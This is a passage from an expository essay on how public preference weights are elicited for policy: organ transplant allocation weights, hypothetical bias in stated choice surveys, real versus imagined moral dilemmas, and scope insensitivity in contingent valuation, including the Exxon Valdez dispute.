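| Post-transplant survival | 3 | 19.4 | 12.9 | 25 |
| Candidate biology | – | 17.8 | 17.5 | 15 |
| Being a child | 4 | 22.3 | 31.6 | 20 |
| Prior living donor | – | 12.8 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Placement efficiency | 81 | 9.8 | 6.3 | 10 |

The committee's October figures come from its second attempt, after it had seen the community's answers. It moved slightly towards the community on survival, from 9.9 to 12.9 per cent, and further away on children, from 25.5 to 31.6.

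### How simulations led to 10 per cent

Members still found the weights abstract. According to the OPTN (2021) minutes for 18 March, one member welcomed a plan to show the committee where the benefits of each weight plateau.

Papalexopoulos and colleagues, a team from MIT and the non-profit that ran OPTN, worked backwards from outcomes to weights. They ran many random sets of weights through a simulator built on patients and donors from 2009 to 2011, then fitted linear formulas that predict each outcome from the six weights. These formulas let a computer search for good weights in seconds. In the main analysis, the computer minimised deaths on the waiting list while keeping gaps in transplant rates between groups (such as ages and blood types) no larger than under the old policy. The team varied the limit on how far a typical lung could travel and found the fewest deaths achievable at each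 distance, which gives a Pareto front for two outcomes.

The curve bent where placement efficiency had a weight of about 10 per cent. With lower weights, lungs travelled farther but few additional deaths were prevented, while with higher weights distances fell but deaths rose quickly. The old policy was far from the Pareto front, since a new one with the same median distance could prevent more than 100 deaths a year.

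On 31 March, according to the OPTN (2021) minutes, the committee asked for fuller simulations at 10, 15 and 20 per cent, but not at its own AHP result of about 6 per cent. In June it chose 10 per cent. According to the OPTN (2021) minutes for that meeting, a higher weight shortens distances but leads to more deaths on the waiting list, lower survival after transplant and larger differences between regions. Slides published by the Organ Donation Alliance (2021) show a predicted fall in deaths within a year on the waiting list from 435 to 260, and a predicted rise in the median distance from 195 to 353 nautical miles. The policy came into force on 9 March 2023.

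### What a preference for the bend assumes

The committee used the bend in the curve to set the weight on placement efficiency at 10 per cent. That is very close to the community's 9.8 per cent, but the reasons given in the minutes concern the curve and the simulations. The AHP results did show that both the community and the committee wanted a weight far below 81 per cent. Weimer (2025), in *Evidence and Values in Continuous Distribution Design*, concludes that the weights became design features in optimisation exercises more than statements of values.

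That conclusion fits distance better than it fits the balance between urgency and survival. In the simulations, giving urgency twice the weight of survival produced the largest gains on the waiting list, with only minor changes in survival after transplant. The committee still chose equal weights, and the June minutes record the community's wish for better survival. Equal weights also gave younger patients more transplants, which the chair supported by appealing to "fair innings", the idea that people who have not yet had a normal lifespan have a stronger claim. Equal weights are close to the community's 48 to 52 and far from the committee's own 69 to 31.

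The committee set the weight for children at 20 per cent, although the MIT curves put the point of diminishing returns at about 15. Members chose the higher weight because they wanted adults to outrank children only rarely. They reached this view partly by looking at ranked lists of patients, so they put a judgement about the rule ahead of the outcomes shown in the curves.

Choosing the policy at the bend in the trade-off curve is also a value judgement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cutting the weight on placement efficiency from 20 to 10 per cent prevents 60 deaths and adds 100 miles to the median distance, while cutting it from 10 to 5 per cent prevents 5 more deaths and adds another 100 miles. The bend, at 10 per cent, is the best choice for anyone who would accept 100 extra miles to prevent 60 deaths but not to prevent 5. Someone who thinks no reduction in flying could justify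 five deaths would choose 5 per cent.

A sharp bend can still make agreement easier, because people with quite different rates of exchange can prefer the same policy there. Policy B in the ambulance example is at such a bend, which is why it scores highest over a wide range of weights. Committee members who disagree about the value of a mile could agree on 10 per cent. A gentle bend is less helpful, since stretching one axis can move the point where the curve seems to turn most sharply. The location of the bend also depends on the simulator and on which outcomes are on the graph.

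### Blood type O and later changes

The 2021 simulations wrongly predicted more transplants for patients with type O blood. Swanner reports that the number fell from 308 in the three months before the new policy to 276 in the three months after, while it rose for every other blood type. About half of the patients on the list had type O, yet their share of transplants fell from 45.8 to 35.4 per cent. Analysts then found that the simulator had let type O patients receive lungs from donors of any blood type. In fact, they can receive lungs only from type O donors, and patients with other blood types can receive those lungs too.

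Blood type had a weight of 5 out of 100, which the committee had kept low partly because simulations suggested that a higher weight would favour type O too much. But the rating scale mattered more than the weight. Type O is the hardest type to match, yet the scale was so steep that type O patients had a rating of only 0.091 and received 0.455 of a possible 5 points. In September 2023 OPTN left the weight at 5 and changed the scale so that they received all 5 points, eleven times as many. People who had told OPTN how important candidate biology was could not have known which of these two policies they were supporting.

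The change helped type O patients. *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase After Modified Blood Type*, from HRSA, the federal agency that oversees OPTN, reports that they received 11.6 per cent more lung-alone transplants in the first three months. *Impact of the lung allocation system score modification by blood type* (Lyden, Valapour and colleagues, 2025) adjusted for differences between patients, such as urgency and height, and found that the transplant rate for type O rose by 29 per cent. That was still only about half the rate for comparable type A patients before the change.

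Lyden and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the revised scale had applied from the start. In the first six and a half months, about 58 more type O patients would have received transplants, and about 58 fewer patients with types A and B. Total deaths would have stayed at about 105, with 4.6 fewer among type O patients and 4.8 more among types A and B. The case for the revision therefore rests on equal access more than on lives saved, and participants in the AHP exercise were not asked how much equal access was worth. The International Society for Heart and Lung Transplantation (ISHLT) had warned that the full 5 points might favour type O patients too much.

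Changing one attribute also altered the influence of others. The gap in transplant rates between taller and shorter patients narrowed after the revision, even though the points for height stayed the same. Lyden and colleagues consider this unsurprising in a composite score, but warn that such side effects can be counterintuitive.

OPTN's board changed the lung policy again by emergency action on 20 November 2025, after a directive from HRSA, with public comment to follow within six months (OPTN 2026). The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) objected to how the decision was made and asked for patients to have a meaningful part in such decisions. Weimer describes how similar proposals were developed for kidneys, pancreases and livers. Zilberstein and colleagues note that continuous distribution for hearts was still only under consideration in October 2026.

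### Asking about outcomes for hearts

Zilberstein and colleagues asked people to compare whole allocation systems. In one question, option B offered 0.7 more years of life per donated heart than option A and 692 fewer deaths a year on the waiting list. But it meant 95 fewer transplants a year, and 55 fewer for patients from disadvantaged areas. People could choose A, B or "too close to call". The hypothetical options did not have to be achievable, so researchers can reuse the resulting weights if medicine or the supply of hearts changes.

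The method is adaptive, so each question depends on the earlier answers. In the ambulance example, a resident who prefers B to A must have a w below 0.70. If the resident also prefers B to D, w must be above 0.389. The most informative next question offers two options that someone with a w near the middle of that range would value equally. With six objectives, the possible weights form a five-dimensional region instead of a line, and each answer rules out part of it.

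The algorithm uses up to 30 questions, each of which cuts the remaining region of possible weights through the middle. If the region is still too large, then in a second stage the person ranks small samples of options, and the algorithm discards every option that the ranking rules out as the person's favourite. The second stage guarantees weights within a chosen tolerance if the person's answers follow a weighted sum. Unlike the basic logit model, which pools many people's choices, the method estimates separate weights for each person.

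The researchers shared the survey with academic communities. Twenty-six people, 14 of them with doctorates, finished it after about 40 questions on average (the range was 17 to 74). Another 22 quit, typically after about eight questions, and the researchers removed them from the study. The weights therefore describe people who were willing to answer dozens of difficult questions about who lives and dies. Those who quit may have been busy, or they may have found the trade-offs too hard or objectionable.

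The researchers then tested the weights on ten more questions per person. The weights predicted 75.8 per cent of the answers exactly, or 80 per cent excluding the "too close to call" answers. Guessing between A and B would have been right about half the time. If predictions within 0.1 on the utility scale also count as correct, the weights' accuracy rises to 91.2 per cent.

A weighted sum might be too simple to capture a person's real preferences, so the researchers also tried language models. They gave three models the answers and written explanations of the 13 people who had explained their choices. The weighted sum predicted 82.3 per cent of this group's test answers, and the best language-model method predicted 79.2 per cent. That is a difference of four answers out of 130, so the two performed about equally well. The result supports using a weighted sum as a practical tool. It is weaker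 evidence that people's rates of exchange are constant, because the researchers did not test formulas that let the rates vary.

The researchers averaged the 26 sets of weights, one of several ways to combine them, and trained a policy to maximise the resulting utility. In simulations of April to December 2019, they compared it with the current policy and with a greedy rule that gives each heart to the patient who would gain the most years of life from it. The score in the last row is each policy's utility divided by that of an ideal policy with perfect knowledge of future donors and patients.

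| Objective | Mean weight | Current policy | Greedy rule | Optimised policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 |
| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% |
| Transplant within one year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% |
| Transplant rate, disadvantaged areas | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Transplant rate, hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% |
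| Miles travelled per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 |
| Score | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The greedy rule uses no survey and is designed for only one of the six objectives, yet it achieves about 92 per cent of the optimised policy's improvement over the current one. Knowing that life years matter a lot was enough for most of the gain, and the precise weights added little. The precise weights are also hardly needed to reject the current policy. The optimised policy does better on every objective except distance, so anyone who gives distance a low enough weight will prefer the optimised policy.

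Precise weights matter more in the choice between the greedy rule and the optimised policy. The optimised policy yields about 0.1 fewer life years per heart than the greedy rule, but raises the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points for disadvantaged areas and 3.3 for hard-to-match patients. The two policies differ by only 0.011 in utility, far less than the 0.1 allowance in the accuracy test, so the survey may be too imprecise to show which is better. Respondents also disagreed about how much weight to give hard-to-match patients. The mean was 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so some respondents must have given these patients far more weight than average. They would have good reason to reject the greedy rule, which treats hard-to-match patients worse than the current policy does.

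The researchers calculated the scores with the same average weights they used to train the policy. A score of 0.95 is therefore good evidence that the optimisation works, but it is not evidence that the average values of 26 academics and their contacts are the right target.

### Caring about the rule itself

Questions about outcomes can miss how a policy treats each patient. Two policies could have identical results on all six objectives even though one of them moves members of a certain religion down the list. Most people would reject that policy, but no weights on the objectives could explain why.

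OPTN's ethics paper raises several concerns of this kind. It calls for similar patients to be treated similarly, and cites a federal regulation that limits the use of a patient's place of residence. It also calls for a process that patients can understand. A patient can check a composite score with a calculator, but the optimised heart policy adds a number from a neural network to each patient's expected gain in life years. That would be much harder to explain to a patient who had just missed out on a heart.

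A defender of outcome questions can reply that designers should first exclude unacceptable rules, then use outcome weights to choose among the rest. The ethics paper itself favours starting from outcomes, partly because people can have firm views about results without knowing which points would produce them. If a simulator turns out to be wrong, as it did for blood type, researchers can also fix it and search again with the same outcome weights, whereas a committee that has picked a policy from a faulty curve has to reconsider its choice.

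The reply works well for a flat prohibition, such as a ban on using religion. It works less well when people want equal treatment but would give up some of it for a better result. Giving type O patients extra points treats patients differently by blood type to make their chances of a transplant more equal. Ignoring blood type would treat everyone alike but leave type O patients waiting longer. A survey that lists only transplant rates can't detect an objection to the points themselves. To measure how much that objection matters to people, the survey would have to describe the rule alongside its results and include equal treatment as an objective with its own weight.

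## Hypothetical bias

A resident can tell a researcher that better ambulances are worth $40 a year without having to pay it. The heart transplant survey had the same weakness. The researchers tested its weights only against other hypothetical answers, so they could not show how people would choose if their choices affected real patients.

Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would choose or pay and what they do when the choice is real. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, define it more exactly in terms of a measure the analyst picks, such as median willingness to pay or the weight w. The bias is the part of the difference in that measure that arises because people chose in a hypothetical setting rather than a more realistic one. This definition allows for bias in either direction, since surveys don't always exaggerate.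 Haghani and colleagues quote transport researchers who report that most studies put the value of saved travel time substantially lower in surveys than in real journeys.

Random error is a different problem because noisy answers do not change the ratio of the coefficients. A larger sample reduces random error but not hypothetical bias.

Strategic answering and the wish to look good are two possible causes of the bias. A strategic respondent knows what she wants and misreports it to influence the result. For example, drivers who oppose a new toll road may keep choosing the free route in a survey, which makes them appear to care less about time than they do. Someone who wants to look good picks the generous option because a researcher will see it. Both motives can also affect real choices, so comparing real and hypothetical answers reveals only the part of their effect that changes when the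 stakes become real.

People who answer honestly can also misjudge what they would choose. When they don't have to pay, they may not consider their budget. Psychologists also describe a hot-cold empathy gap, in which calm people misjudge what they will want under pressure.

### How large the gap is

Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which some people say what they would pay for something and others actually pay. Dividing the stated value by the real one gives a ratio, and a ratio of 1 means no bias.

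*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) uses only 28 of the 59 studies it found that reported both hypothetical and actual values, because it required willingness to pay in money and the same method of asking for both. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) was less strict about the method and used 87 studies. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 50 papers. Kanya and colleagues are health economists, but only 36 of their 159 comparisons concern health, and most of those are about prevention, such as treated mosquito nets.

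| Meta-analysis | Comparisons | Median ratio | Mean ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | 83 | 1.35 | 2.60 |
| Atozou and colleagues, all | 462 | 1.41 | 2.11 |
| Atozou and colleagues, no remedy | 291 | 1.58 | 2.52 |
| Atozou and colleagues, with a remedy | 171 | 1.08 | 1.42 |
| Kanya and colleagues | 159 | – | 3.2 (pooled: 1.79) |

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from reporting different averages. The ratios in Murphy and colleagues' data run from 0.76 to 25.08, and a few very large ones pull up the mean. Suppose three studies find ratios of 1.1, 1.3 and 6. The median is 1.3 and the mean is 2.8. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms and so gives extreme ratios less influence, is about 2.05. Kanya and colleagues' pooled figure of 1.79 also averages logarithms and gives more weight to precise studies, so it is a better summary than their 3.2. Together, the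 three reviews suggest that a typical survey overstates willingness to pay by a third to a half, and that some surveys are far off.

The choice of studies matters too. Murphy and colleagues point to a 1987 experiment that used an open-ended question for the hypothetical values and an auction for the real ones. The experiment produced two ratios at least 17 times the average of comparable results, and nobody can tell how much of that came from the change of method. Kanya and colleagues warn that such differences in design are common.

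The reviews disagree more seriously about what makes the bias larger. Murphy and colleagues found weak evidence that it is larger for public goods than for private goods (things people buy for themselves). Atozou and colleagues found nearly identical medians for the two (1.39 and 1.41), and they cite an earlier review that found more bias for private goods. They suspect that previous analysts mishandled studies that each contributed many comparisons. A more basic reason for caution, according to Murphy and colleagues, is that analysts have no accepted theory for choosing which factors to include.

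Murphy and colleagues also found that the bias grows with the stated value. In their simplest model, the ratio is 1.84 when the stated value is about $7 and 2.59 when it is about $27. Part of this may be an artefact, since a survey that produces a high stated value by chance will also have a high ratio.

*Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018), the largest of these reviews, covers 131 studies. Choice experiments were associated with less bias in those studies, as Murphy and colleagues found for choice-based questions in general. This may be because a list of alternatives reminds people what else they could have.

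### Whether choice experiments predict behaviour

Health researchers have also tested DCEs by using the estimated model to predict whether each person will take up a service, such as a vaccination, and then checking what the person did.

Quaife, Terris-Prestholt and colleagues (2018), in *How well do discrete choice experiments predict health choices?*, pooled six studies and estimated that the models correctly predicted the choices of 88 per cent of people who used a service (sensitivity) and 34 per cent of people who did not (specificity).

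Suppose a clinic offers a vaccine to 200 people and 100 accept. At these rates, the model predicts acceptance for 88 of the 100 who accept and 66 of the 100 who refuse, for a total of 154. If only 40 accept, the model still predicts about 141 acceptances.

Quaife and colleagues report that 75 per cent of the 844 predictions were right, but a forecaster who ignored the surveys and predicted that everybody would use the service would have been right about as often. About 65 per cent of the errors were false predictions of uptake, which, combined with the specificity, implies that roughly three-quarters of the people in these studies used the service.

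*Prediction accuracy of discrete choice experiments in health-related research* (Zhang, Anh Ho and colleagues, 2025) updated the review with studies up to July 2024. The ten studies with usable data gave a sensitivity of 89 per cent and a specificity of 52 per cent. With these figures, the clinic in the first example would expect 137 acceptances. A summary measure of accuracy, on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.60 to 0.81. The improvement may be partly due to chance, because the confidence intervals for specificity overlap (23 to 46 per cent in the older review, 32 to 72 in the newer one). Results also varied greatly between studies. Specificity was higher in clinical settings, and sensitivity was higher for prevention than for treatment.

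According to Zhang and colleagues, none of the 14 studies in the review checked whether the rates of exchange between attributes held up outside the survey. For someone who wants trade-off weights, this is the most important finding. Checking predicted uptake is a poor substitute, because a model could exaggerate how many people will accept any vaccine at all, yet be right about how much extra protection makes up for a worse side effect. It could also predict uptake well and get that trade-off wrong.

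### When the bias changes the policy

If people overstate the value of speed and coverage by the same factor, the factor cancels out and w stays the same, but the overstatement still affects decisions about cost. In the contingent valuation example, the median household said it would pay $42.50 a year to move from policy E to policy B. Dividing by 1.35 gives about $31, and dividing by 2 gives about $21. A tax of $30 a year would win a majority in the first case and lose in the second.

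An uneven bias changes w itself. Suppose the residents' true w is 0.55, which selects policy B, but they overstate coverage relative to speed by a factor of k. The survey will then give:

w = 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.45k)

With k = 1.35, w is 0.475 and the survey still selects B. With k = 2, w is 0.379, just below the switch point of 0.389, so the survey selects D. The selection switches from B to D when k is about 1.92.

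In practice the analyst sees only the survey's result and has to infer people's true weights from it. The earlier choice experiment gave w = 0.444, which makes a point of speed worth 0.8 points of coverage. If people overstated the value of coverage by a factor of k, the true figure is 0.8k, and B remains the best policy until k reaches about 2.9. A much smaller error in the other direction would change the choice, because D becomes the best policy if people overstated the value of speed by a factor of more than about 1.26.

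Respondents seem more likely to overstate the value of coverage than of response time. Accepting a slower ambulance so that strangers in remote districts get a faster one looks generous, and people can say so in a survey without having to wait longer themselves. If the transport results carry over, people may also understate the value of time. Both effects would make w too low. But 1.35 and 2 can't be used as estimates of k, because they come from comparing goods with money, not one public objective with another.

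### Remedies

The most popular remedy is a warning script, which economists call cheap talk. In the original 1999 version, researchers tell people before the questions that respondents often overstate what they would pay, explain why this may happen, and ask them to answer as if the choice were real. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, combined 67 studies and found that scripts lower stated values by about 20 per cent on average. That would reduce a ratio of stated to real values from 1.35 to 1.08, but a ratio of 2 only to 1.6. Scripts worked better for public goods, when paired with a budget reminder, and when the actual bias was larger.

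The evidence from choice experiments is patchier. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga (2025), in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, examined 172 articles that printed their scripts, and only 10 per cent of the scripts had all three parts of the original. Of the 12 articles that also tested whether the script worked, three found that it did and four had mixed results. In one of the mixed cases, a study of apples, the script significantly lowered willingness to pay for only one attribute. A remedy that acts on one attribute alone changes the ratios between attributes, which could make the estimated weights less accurate. It is also unclear how a warning about overspending would help someone trading speed against coverage with no price involved.

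With certainty questions, researchers ask people who said yes how sure they are, then count the unsure ones as no. Suppose 61 per cent of residents say yes to a $20 tax, but a quarter of those who say yes rate their certainty below 7 out of 10. Recoding those answers cuts support to 46 per cent, and the tax loses its majority. Penn and Hu's 2018 review found that certainty questions reduce the bias. But the analyst has to choose the cut-off, and without real payments to compare with, has little basis for choosing 7 over 5 or 9.

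A more direct approach is to give participants' answers real consequences. *Can immersive virtual reality be an alternative world* describes this approach for groceries. Participants chose between three granola products in nine rounds with different prices. In such an experiment, researchers draw one round at random, and the participant buys whatever they chose in that round. People's willingness to pay is lower under this procedure than in a purely hypothetical experiment.

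A council cannot sell ambulance policies this way, but it can promise to use the survey's results, if that promise is true. Economists call a survey consequential if people believe that their answers may affect what happens and what they pay. Penn and Hu's 2018 review found that making a survey consequential also reduces the bias. But people who think their answers matter also have a reason to answer strategically. Haghani and colleagues suggest telling them how large the sample is, so that they see little point in trying to manipulate the result. However, this may also convince them that an honest answer makes no difference.

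Atozou and colleagues report lower ratios for studies that used a remedy, but the difference probably overstates the effect of remedies, since those studies may have been better in other ways. Remedies take little effort to add, though, and Haghani and colleagues recommend that every choice experiment include at least one.

### Real and imagined moral choices

In most of these experiments, people spend their own money on themselves or on a good cause. Choosing an ambulance policy mainly means deciding what happens to other people, so experiments on moral choices are a closer match.

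The largest gap comes from FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*. They gave each of 20 people £20 and told them that another participant would receive 20 electric shocks. Paying £1 would cancel a shock, and paying less would weaken it. The 20 people could keep what was left, with a chance of multiplying it by up to ten. They watched a recorded video of the other person's hand, which they believed was live. On average they kept £12.52, while another 26 people who only imagined the situation said they would keep £1.53. When the researchers described the experiment to 88 others, 74 per cent predicted the opposite, that people would keep less when the shocks were real.

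The two versions differed in more than the stakes. The imagined one was a short written passage with a single decision, while participants in the real one met the other person and made 20 decisions. A second study added more context to the imagined version, and the answers moved closer to real behaviour. Some of the gap therefore came from a lack of context, which survey designers can fix.

Participants in that experiment could profit from someone else's pain. Results are less consistent when the person choosing has nothing to gain. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) told 192 students that five mice were about to receive a painful shock, and that pressing a button would shock a single mouse instead. No mouse was actually shocked. Another 83 students imagined the same choice. In the real version 84 per cent pressed the button, while 66 per cent of those imagining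 it said they would.

In *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, Colman, Gold and Pulford reply that their earlier experiment found the reverse. Participants could save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making one other child lose a meal. Among British participants, 91 per cent said they would do it and 80 per cent did. Among Chinese participants, the figures were 73 and 49 per cent. Colman and colleagues also doubt that all the students in the mouse experiment believed the shocks were real, because such experiments are now well known. Since there are results in both directions, an analyst has no basis for a standard correction.

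People's hypothetical answers can predict how they will act relative to others even if the group's average shifts when the choice is real. Bostyn and colleagues concluded from the mouse experiment that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for behaviour. Evans and Brandt (2019) reanalysed the data and found that people who preferred to minimise total harm in hypothetical dilemmas were more willing to press the button, with no sign that the link was weaker in the real version.

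Newer experiments support a link between hypothetical and real choices, though not a strong one. *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* reports two studies in which 794 people chose between letting two people receive real shocks and giving a shock to a third person instead. According to the abstract, participants' earlier answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted their choices. In an essay on the same research, *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest". Some participants gave reasons that the standard dilemmas leave out, such as that two people suffering together at least have each other.

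*Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (Dickinson, 2026) used money in place of pain. In an online experiment, 301 people decided whether to divert a trolley that would destroy other participants' $1 bonuses, while their own bonus was safe. All of them had answered ordinary trolley problems four to five years earlier, and those answers were statistically significant predictors of the new choices. However, about 80 per cent of the sample came from the extremes of a personality scale, which could make the link look stronger than it would be in the general public.

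### What to compare the answers with

Researchers measure hypothetical bias by comparing hypothetical choices with real ones. Haghani and colleagues sort the settings for these choices into five degrees of realism, from an ordinary survey to natural behaviour that people don't know anyone is recording. They found 39 evaluations of choice experiments that compared a survey with a laboratory task that had some real consequences, and only seven that used natural behaviour. Much of what economists call real behaviour is therefore behaviour in an experiment.

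Real payments can also misstate what a good is worth to people. Murphy and colleagues assume that people's cash payments equal the good's value to them. This is reasonable for a chocolate bar but doubtful for a voluntary donation to a public good, because someone who values the good may let others pay for it. Their real payment is then lower than the good's value to them, so the ratio of hypothetical to real payments exaggerates the bias in the survey.

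People cannot trade speed for strangers' coverage in any market, so no market behaviour shows how they would choose between the two. House prices near ambulance stations might reveal how much people want a fast ambulance for themselves, but not how they think a region should share its crews.

*Characterising public opinion for food-based fiscal policies in the UK*, a choice experiment on food taxes and subsidies, argues that hypothetical bias is less worrying when researchers are measuring public support for a policy, because support is itself a stated preference. The paper accepts that people may still answer untruthfully, for instance to look good. Its argument is sound if the council wants residents' opinions, but less convincing if the council wants to know how they would vote on a tax they would then have to pay.

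There is also a case for preferring the hypothetical answer. Colman and colleagues point out that judging what is right differs from predicting one's own behaviour, and that people weigh things besides morality when they act. The participants who kept £12.52 may well have thought they should keep less. A council that wants to know how residents think ambulances should be shared has little reason to prefer choices made under temptation.

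But people can also learn something from real situations. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, Gold, Pulford and Colman (2014) asked people to judge someone else's decision in a game show, where pressing a button would save five contestants' winnings at the expense of one other contestant's. In an imagined show with large prizes, more people thought that a member of the audience should press the button than that a fellow contestant should. The pattern reversed when the researchers staged a show in the laboratory with real decisions. Because people were judging another person's action, a failure to predict their own behaviour cannot explain the difference. The experiment cannot show which judgement was better.

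The best available benchmark for the ambulance service is probably a small choice with real consequences. The council could tell a random half of the sample that their answers will decide where one spare ambulance is stationed next month, and ask the other half the same questions hypothetically. If both halves give a w of about 0.44, hypothetical bias is little reason to distrust the main survey. If the first half gives 0.44 and the second 0.35, the two weights select different policies. The council would then have to decide whether the real stakes made people more careful or more selfish.

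## Scope insensitivity

People who answer sincerely, even with real stakes, may give too little attention to how much of a good they are getting. Scope sensitivity is the extent to which stated values change with the amount offered. If residents would pay about the same for 5 extra points of remote coverage as for 15, then the value of a single point, and therefore w, depends on which number the survey used.

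### Three tests

The easiest scope test to pass is whether people would pay more for a larger improvement. Suppose one group of residents would pay $20 a year to raise remote coverage from 50 to 55, and a similar group would pay $24 to raise it from 50 to 65. These answers pass, but they imply that a point of coverage is worth $4 to the first group and $1.60 to the second. If a point of speed is worth $2, w is 0.33 for the first group, which selects policy D, and 0.56 for the second, which selects B.

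A stricter test is whether value rises enough as coverage increases. Economists have not agreed on how much is enough, because people can reasonably care less about each additional point of coverage than about the one before.

The adding-up test avoids that difficulty. Researchers tell a third group that the council has already raised coverage from 50 to 55 and charged each household $20 for it, then ask what they would pay to go from 55 to 65. The two steps produce the same total increase as the single large one, so the payments should also total $24, and the third group should say $4. If they say $18, diminishing value cannot explain the difference, because they were valuing only the later points.

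### Nested goods and oiled birds

Daniel Kahneman raised the problem at a workshop in 1984, using a short telephone survey in Ontario. People seemed willing to pay almost as much to clean up the lakes in one small region, Muskoka, as to clean up all the lakes in the province. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, objects that Kahneman never published a statistical test of this. From Kahneman's graph, Carson estimates that people were willing to pay about 50 per cent more for the whole province than for Muskoka.

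In 1992 Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch published a more careful experiment, also conducted by telephone. They used three goods, each of which was supposed to include the next. One group valued all three, from broadest to narrowest, a second valued the middle one and then the narrowest, and a third valued only the narrowest. The table gives mean willingness to pay, with medians in brackets.

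| Good | Group 1 (66 people) | Group 2 (78 people) | Group 3 (74 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental services | $135.91 ($50) | – | – |
| Disaster preparedness | $29.06 ($10) | $151.60 ($50) | – |
| Rescue equipment and personnel | $14.12 ($1) | $74.65 ($16) | $122.64 ($25) |

Three groups were each asked first about a different good, and their answers averaged $136, $152 and $123. The differences were not statistically significant, although the first good was meant to include the other two. People asked only about rescue equipment valued it at $123 on average, while people who had already said what they would pay for the two broader goods valued it at $14. Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were paying for the moral satisfaction of contributing to a good cause.

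Carson replies that economic theory predicts the fall from $123 to $14, for the same reasons that it predicts other effects of question order. The similar first answers are harder to explain. Carson argues that the first group had little reason to think "environmental services" included disaster preparedness, which interviewers described at length only to the second group. If so, respondents did not share the researchers' view that one good was part of the other.

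In the most famous example, William Desvousges and colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta malls what they would pay for a programme to stop birds from dying in oil ponds. Different groups read that the programme would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88, and the median was $25 in every group.

The questionnaire also described these numbers as "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" and "about 2%" of the bird population. Carson (2012), in *Contingent Valuation: A Practical Alternative when Prices Aren't Available*, suggests that many professional ecologists would have answered the same way given those percentages. Michael Hanemann later repeated the survey in a mall with 1 and 10 per cent of the population at risk, and found a sizeable and statistically significant difference between the answers. This is a good defence of the shoppers, but it is a problem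 for anyone who wants a weight per bird, because the weight would then depend on how the designers described the population.

A few extreme answers can also determine the result of such a study. David Schkade and John Payne put the bird questions to 87 people who thought aloud as they answered. The mean answers were $84, $62 and $122, which do not rise steadily with the number of birds. When Carson dropped the two largest answers, the means became $54, $62 and $88, an increase of only about 60 per cent for a hundred times as many birds.

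### The Exxon Valdez dispute

Economists argued fiercely about these experiments because a lot of money depended on them. After the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in March 1989, the state hired Carson, Hanemann and others to value the damage. Most Americans would never visit the coast, but many still cared about it, and economists call the value they place on it passive use value. From a contingent valuation survey, the team estimated that the American public would be willing to pay about $3 billion to avoid a similar spill. By comparison, three economists critical of the method put the direct losses from missed recreation at $4 million. Alaska's side shared the survey results with Exxon, which later settled for roughly $3 billion, including about $2 billion for response and restoration.

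Exxon had meanwhile paid for its own research, including both bird studies, and presented it at a conference. The overall conclusion was that contingent valuation is unreliable. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman, two of the critics, wrote in 1994 that either the surveys behind such results were defective or the method does not measure preferences accurately. They leaned towards the second explanation, partly because they knew of no comparable tests by the method's supporters.

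The US Department of Commerce asked a panel chaired by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to evaluate the method. In 1993 the panel, usually called the NOAA panel after the department's ocean agency, cautiously supported the method as a starting point for assessing damages in court. But the panel required surveys for litigation to pass a split-sample scope test, in which separate groups value a smaller and a larger version of the same good. It also listed "inadequate responsiveness" to scope among the faults that would make a survey unreliable.

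The supporters have the better evidence on the first test, whether value rises at all. Carson's 1997 review found about 30 split-sample tests that rejected scope insensitivity. In two large face-to-face surveys, one on DDT deposits off Los Angeles and one on a conservation zone in Australia, people would pay nearly twice as much for the larger good. Both goods had mainly passive use value, which critics considered the most suspect kind.

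Failures are still fairly common. Heberlein, Wilson and colleagues (2001), in *Rethinking the Scope Test as a Criterion for Validity in Contingent Valuation*, count 22 studies in Carson's review, of which four failed and two had mixed results. They compare this to a theory of gravity that failed for one rock in five. A later count by Desvousges and two colleagues found that only a little more than a third of studies passed outright. Whitehead (2024), in *They doth protest too much, methinks*, objects that this count puts honest papers at a disadvantage, because a paper that reports how its results change under different assumptions is likely to be classed as "mixed". One of Whitehead's own papers counted as a pass only because a journal had insisted on cutting such checks. The objection is fair, but it also suggests that some published passes are weaker than they look.

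The second test, whether value rises enough, is harder to settle. In an Exxon-sponsored survey on wilderness, people would pay an average of $29 to protect one area from development and $79 to protect all 57, which together had about ten times the acreage. Whitehead proposes summarising such results as a scope elasticity, roughly the percentage rise in value for each 1 per cent rise in quantity. The elasticity would be 1 if value rose in proportion to quantity, but it is about 0.44 for the wilderness areas and about 0.02 for the original bird study. Desvousges, Mathews and Train (2020) respond in *Reply to Whitehead* that this only changes the question to whether the elasticity is large enough.

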